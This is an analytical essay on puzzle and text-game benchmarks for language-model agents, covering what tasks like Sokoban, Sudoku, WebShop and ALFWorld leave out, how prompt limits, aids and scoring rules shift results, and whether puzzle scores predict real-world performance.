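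Bandit, the slot-machine task, belongs with the text tasks because Wang, Ma and colleagues prompt the agent to judge the two arms by the meaning of their names. A sample answer ranks "Golden Chalice" above "Rotten Apple".

The table lists what a solution requires, which isn't always what a successful agent used. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, point out that high rewards can come from memorised ways of acting. In their test, an agent explores a grid world without reward, then has to fill in hidden parts of a picture, notice when the world's rules have changed, or plan a route to a given layout. A Sokoban score includes no such tests, so an agent can win without being able to tell whether a box could still reach some other square.

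### What the puzzles leave out

Each puzzle has an exact goal that never changes. A person who asks an agent to plan a trip may be vague about the budget and change the dates halfway through, and the agent has to notice and perhaps ask. The puzzles have no customer or colleague to ask, and no opponent.

In their usual form, these benchmarks give the agent no tools or files. The agent only outputs moves, so it never edits a document, checks a calendar or decides which program to run. CubeBench, which let agents write code, is an exception. The benchmarks also give the agent little to read. A 6×6 Sokoban board is 36 characters, and even 2048, which lasts for hundreds of turns, has only 16 cells at a time. An agent that works with contracts or a large codebase has to find the few relevant lines among thousands.

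Most of these puzzles also give the agent all the relevant information at the start, whereas a real task usually begins with finding out what the situation is. In Sokoban, for example, the agent can see the whole board. Exceptions among the puzzles include Minesweeper, the single-face views in CubeBench and games that hide their rules.

Most of the puzzles are short. In 2024, Paglieri and colleagues made the same complaint about agent benchmarks in general, which then involved at most a few dozen rounds of interaction. They estimate that NetHack, the hardest of their six games, takes between 10,000 and 100,000 turns. Among the puzzles, only 2048 comes anywhere near that.

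Chen and colleagues write that they have not verified whether their training method works for web navigation, tool use or robot control. *SokoBench* acknowledges that success or failure on its corridors may not carry over to richer planning problems.

### What WebShop and ALFWorld leave out

The text tasks cover some of these gaps, but they require little planning. A purchase takes a search, a few clicks and a decision. An ALFWorld task follows a standard order of finding an object, taking it, perhaps washing or heating it, and putting it down. A poor choice in either task wastes steps but rarely makes success impossible, whereas a wrong first push in Sokoban can make the level unsolvable.

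Many versions also tell the agent what it can do. RAGEN's WebShop and Jiang and colleagues' ALFWorld both list every available action. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives its ALFWorld agent only ten skill templates, such as "heat [object] with [object]", and the agent fills in the objects. Choosing from a complete list is easier than filling in a template, and both are easier than working out what an unfamiliar website allows. Scores from these versions are therefore weak evidence about an agent's ability to find possible actions.

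The text tasks leave out some of the same things as the puzzles. The shopper never changes the request or answers questions, though a shop assistant would probably ask whether "good in the rain" means waterproof.

### How test settings change the scores

Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B on a 6×6 FrozenLake board and the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a 4×4 board, which probably explains why the larger model scores lower, both untrained (6.9% against 17.2%) and after SPA (41.3% against 70.9%). When Wang, Ma and colleagues gave both sizes of model the same tests, the untrained larger model scored higher on both firm ice (0.24 against 0.16) and slippery ice (0.33 against 0.20).

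The benchmarks differ in how long a reply they allow. Wang, Ma and colleagues' Sudoku prompt limits a reply to 150 words. Chen and colleagues cap replies at 400 tokens and tell the model to keep Sudoku answers under 50 words, while *SokoBench* allows 32,768 tokens. The shorter limits rule out some methods. Comparing all twelve turns of a 2×2 cube by writing out each result, for example, takes 288 stickers.

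Scores can depend heavily on how much room a model has to reason. On *Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions about images from games and real scenes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.3% without its thinking mode and 69.8% with it. Three open models gained between 6 and 11 points. A short output cap may therefore hold back the strongest models most, unless it excludes the reasoning they do before the visible reply, as it does for some commercial models.

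An agent that sends five moves at once has to predict the four intermediate boards, which it would see if it sent one move at a time. Wang, Ma and colleagues allow one action per turn, but their printed prompts for Sokoban, FrozenLake and Rubik's Cube tell the agent to answer with a sequence of actions, so a model that takes the prompt literally breaks that limit.

Small models often lose games because their replies are in the wrong format. Chen and colleagues found that many failures in their data collection came from models not following the required format, and that removing the faulty samples made a one-billion-parameter model's training more stable. The markers that *lmgame-Bench* required had a similar effect on its untrained model's WebShop score.

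Tests also differ in how they handle invalid replies. After an invalid action in BALROG, the agent receives an error message and the game carries out a default action, which in some games does nothing and in others is a step such as "north". On a Sokoban board, an automatic step north could push a box into a corner. In the same study, Google's Gemini models scored zero on a text adventure because Google's interface flagged harmless prompts as unsafe.

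*General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Sokoban, Tetris, 2048 and Candy Crush, with and without aids. One aid converts the board into a list of objects with their coordinates, and the other keeps a record of recent moves. Without aids, seven of the ten models tested both ways scored zero on Sokoban. With both aids, three of those seven scored above zero. The board-reading aid alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 1.0 to 6.0, so its low score without aids mostly reflected trouble reading the board.

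Zhang, Yu and colleagues also tested a player that moves at random. It scored 100.4 on 2048, beating five of the ten models playing without aids, and it beat eight of the ten on Candy Crush. In Sokoban it scored zero. Without a random baseline, a reader could mistake a 2048 score of 95 for a respectable one, and few of the studies of small puzzles report one.

Feedback can raise the chance level further. Wang, Ma and colleagues' Sudoku environment reports which entries conflict with others. Their example puzzle has six empty cells, so there are only 24 possible entries, and the agent may make 20. An agent could find many of the digits by trial and error, with little deduction.

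A model's score depends on what the benchmark counts as a solution. Besides its exact-match rule, *SokoBench* reports a softer score for partly correct plans. The softer score gives almost full marks to a plan that stops one move early and leaves the box short of the target, but zero to a plan that runs one move too long, even though that plan would win the actual game. The choice of rule can matter even more for strong models. Astra solved all of Cheng and Ling's sliding puzzles, but it would have failed most of them if only shortest solutions had counted.

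**Number of runs.** Chen and colleagues report single runs, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues ran each model three times per game, or once if it was expensive. Even five runs can be too few to show that one model is better than another. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), which tests models on a large family of simple video games including Sokoban, ran each model five times on each level. The largest possible difference between two models is then five wins against none. If the models were equally good and won five of their ten runs between them, a gap that large in either direction would occur with probability 2/252, or 0.008. That would be significant for a single pair of models, but the study compares many pairs on many levels, and after a correction for the number of comparisons, no difference between two models on a level was statistically significant.

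### Do puzzle scores predict performance on practical tasks?

*Game2Real-Bench* covers the most models. Liu, Feng and colleagues gave 25 models 1,000 questions about 18 toy games and 400 about real images and videos, including one type that asks which photograph shows the next stage of assembling furniture. They matched the two sets by the kind of reasoning required, not by appearance. Across the models, the correlation between scores on the two sets was 0.935.

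That is a strong relation, but the models ranged from two billion parameters to the largest commercial systems, and bigger models tend to do better at everything. The published scores allow a narrower comparison. Among ten open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, leaving out one that is far ahead of the rest, the correlation is about 0.72. At the top it breaks down:

| Model | Games | Real scenes |
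|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.9% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.0% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.3% | 58.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol leads Gemini by 15 points on the games but trails it by 2 on the real scenes. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, comes last of the four on the games but beats Claude on the real scenes. The models' scores differ more on the games, which Liu, Feng and colleagues count as an advantage, but some of those differences apparently don't carry over to the real tasks.

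These are also single questions about pictures, with no environment to act in. In the same study, putting one solved game question in the prompt before each test question lowered the average accuracy of four open models by 1.3 points. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.9 points on questions about constraints and fell by the same amount on questions about fine visual detail.

There is less evidence for agents. Among the six untrained models that Yu and colleagues tested on both Sokoban and ALFWorld, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.83, but ALFWorld is itself a simplified game. *The Token Games* (2026) uses a more practical comparison. In its duels, language models set puzzles for one another, and each model is rated on the results. These ratings have a rank correlation of 0.72 with scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software. The correlation is about as high for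 graduate-level science questions (0.77) and higher for ARC-AGI (0.84).

Such uniform results suggest that the duels mostly measure general ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for abstract tests adapted from psychology. Across ten models, the average score on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average score on 11 well-known benchmarks. If every difficult test ranks models in nearly the same order, a puzzle adds little information about practical work beyond what a science exam provides.

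Other results are less favourable. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) reports that models that scored higher on the ARC-AGI puzzles often weren't rated higher by people comparing models' answers. *APTBench* (2025) found weak and mostly negative correlations between scores on tests of knowledge, coding and maths and scores on tests of agents that repair software, use a terminal or serve customers. None of those general tests is a grid puzzle, but the result weakens the idea that one general ability determines performance on every test. If the models were close in ability, small differences in training could have affected their scores more than ability did. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 did well on Sokoban images but never succeeded with the robot arm.

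Zhang, Yu and colleagues report strong correlations between models' scores on Sokoban and on maths and coding benchmarks. They compared eight models' scores on four games and 20 benchmarks. With so few models, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and about four of the 80 comparisons would pass that test by chance alone. The benchmarks cover subjects such as physics, vision and language, but not practical work done by agents.

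All of these correlations come from models that the experimenters hadn't trained on the puzzles, and such training can remove the correlation. Wang, Ma and colleagues' trained 3-billion-parameter agent beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on their puzzles, but this doesn't show that it is the better general agent. A puzzle score is reasonable evidence of general strength when the models differ widely in ability and none has been trained on the puzzle, but it is poor evidence for choosing between two leading models, especially if their developers may have trained them on such games.

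### The case for puzzles and the case against

Researchers can adjust a puzzle's difficulty in small steps, by adding a box or another scrambling turn, while keeping everything else the same, which is much harder to do with a website. But these changes don't always make a puzzle harder. Extra scrambling turns on a cube often cancel out, and a longer river crossing can be easier. Using a solver to measure each puzzle's true distance from the goal partly solves this problem.

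A program can also check a puzzle's solution exactly. In *Game2Real-Bench*, the checker recomputes the answer, allows for every valid alternative and, where the question requires the best solution, compares the reply with a solver's optimum. Yao and colleagues also wanted automatic grading for WebShop, so that agents could learn without constant human feedback, but their formula depends on attributes that somebody had to assign to each product. Exact checking covers only the result, so an agent that wins with a nonsensical explanation, like the one in RAGEN's documentation, gets full credit.

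The third advantage is that researchers can generate new instances. Liu, Feng and colleagues generated their test questions from random seeds that they hadn't used for the training set, then removed any overlap between the two sets. This rules out memorised answers but not practice on the same kind of game. The new games in ARC-AGI-3 reduce that problem but don't remove it.

The main objection to puzzles is that they are narrow, as the table of abilities shows. But their narrowness also makes errors easy to locate. In one of Liu, Feng and colleagues' examples, Qwen3.8-27B followed a game of Mancala correctly for most of its moves and then missed a capture. The exact move where it went wrong is easy to identify, whereas a similar slip in a failed software repair could be hard to find among hours of work. This is a good reason to use puzzles for diagnosis, but it doesn't make a puzzle score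 a measure of agents' general ability.

Critics also object that a language model achieves nothing useful by solving puzzles that ordinary programs already solve. But the puzzles stand in for problems that nobody has written a solver for. They can do so only if the test forbids the model to use a solver, because otherwise the score may reflect the solver. Having a solver also often makes it possible to check answers exactly and measure difficulty. *SokoBench* gives this as a reason for choosing Sokoban, along with the ease of generating solvable maps. It cites a 2025 study by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues in which OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10–12% of Sokoban puzzles on its own, which is the relevant figure for how well it plans, and about 43% with help from an external planner.
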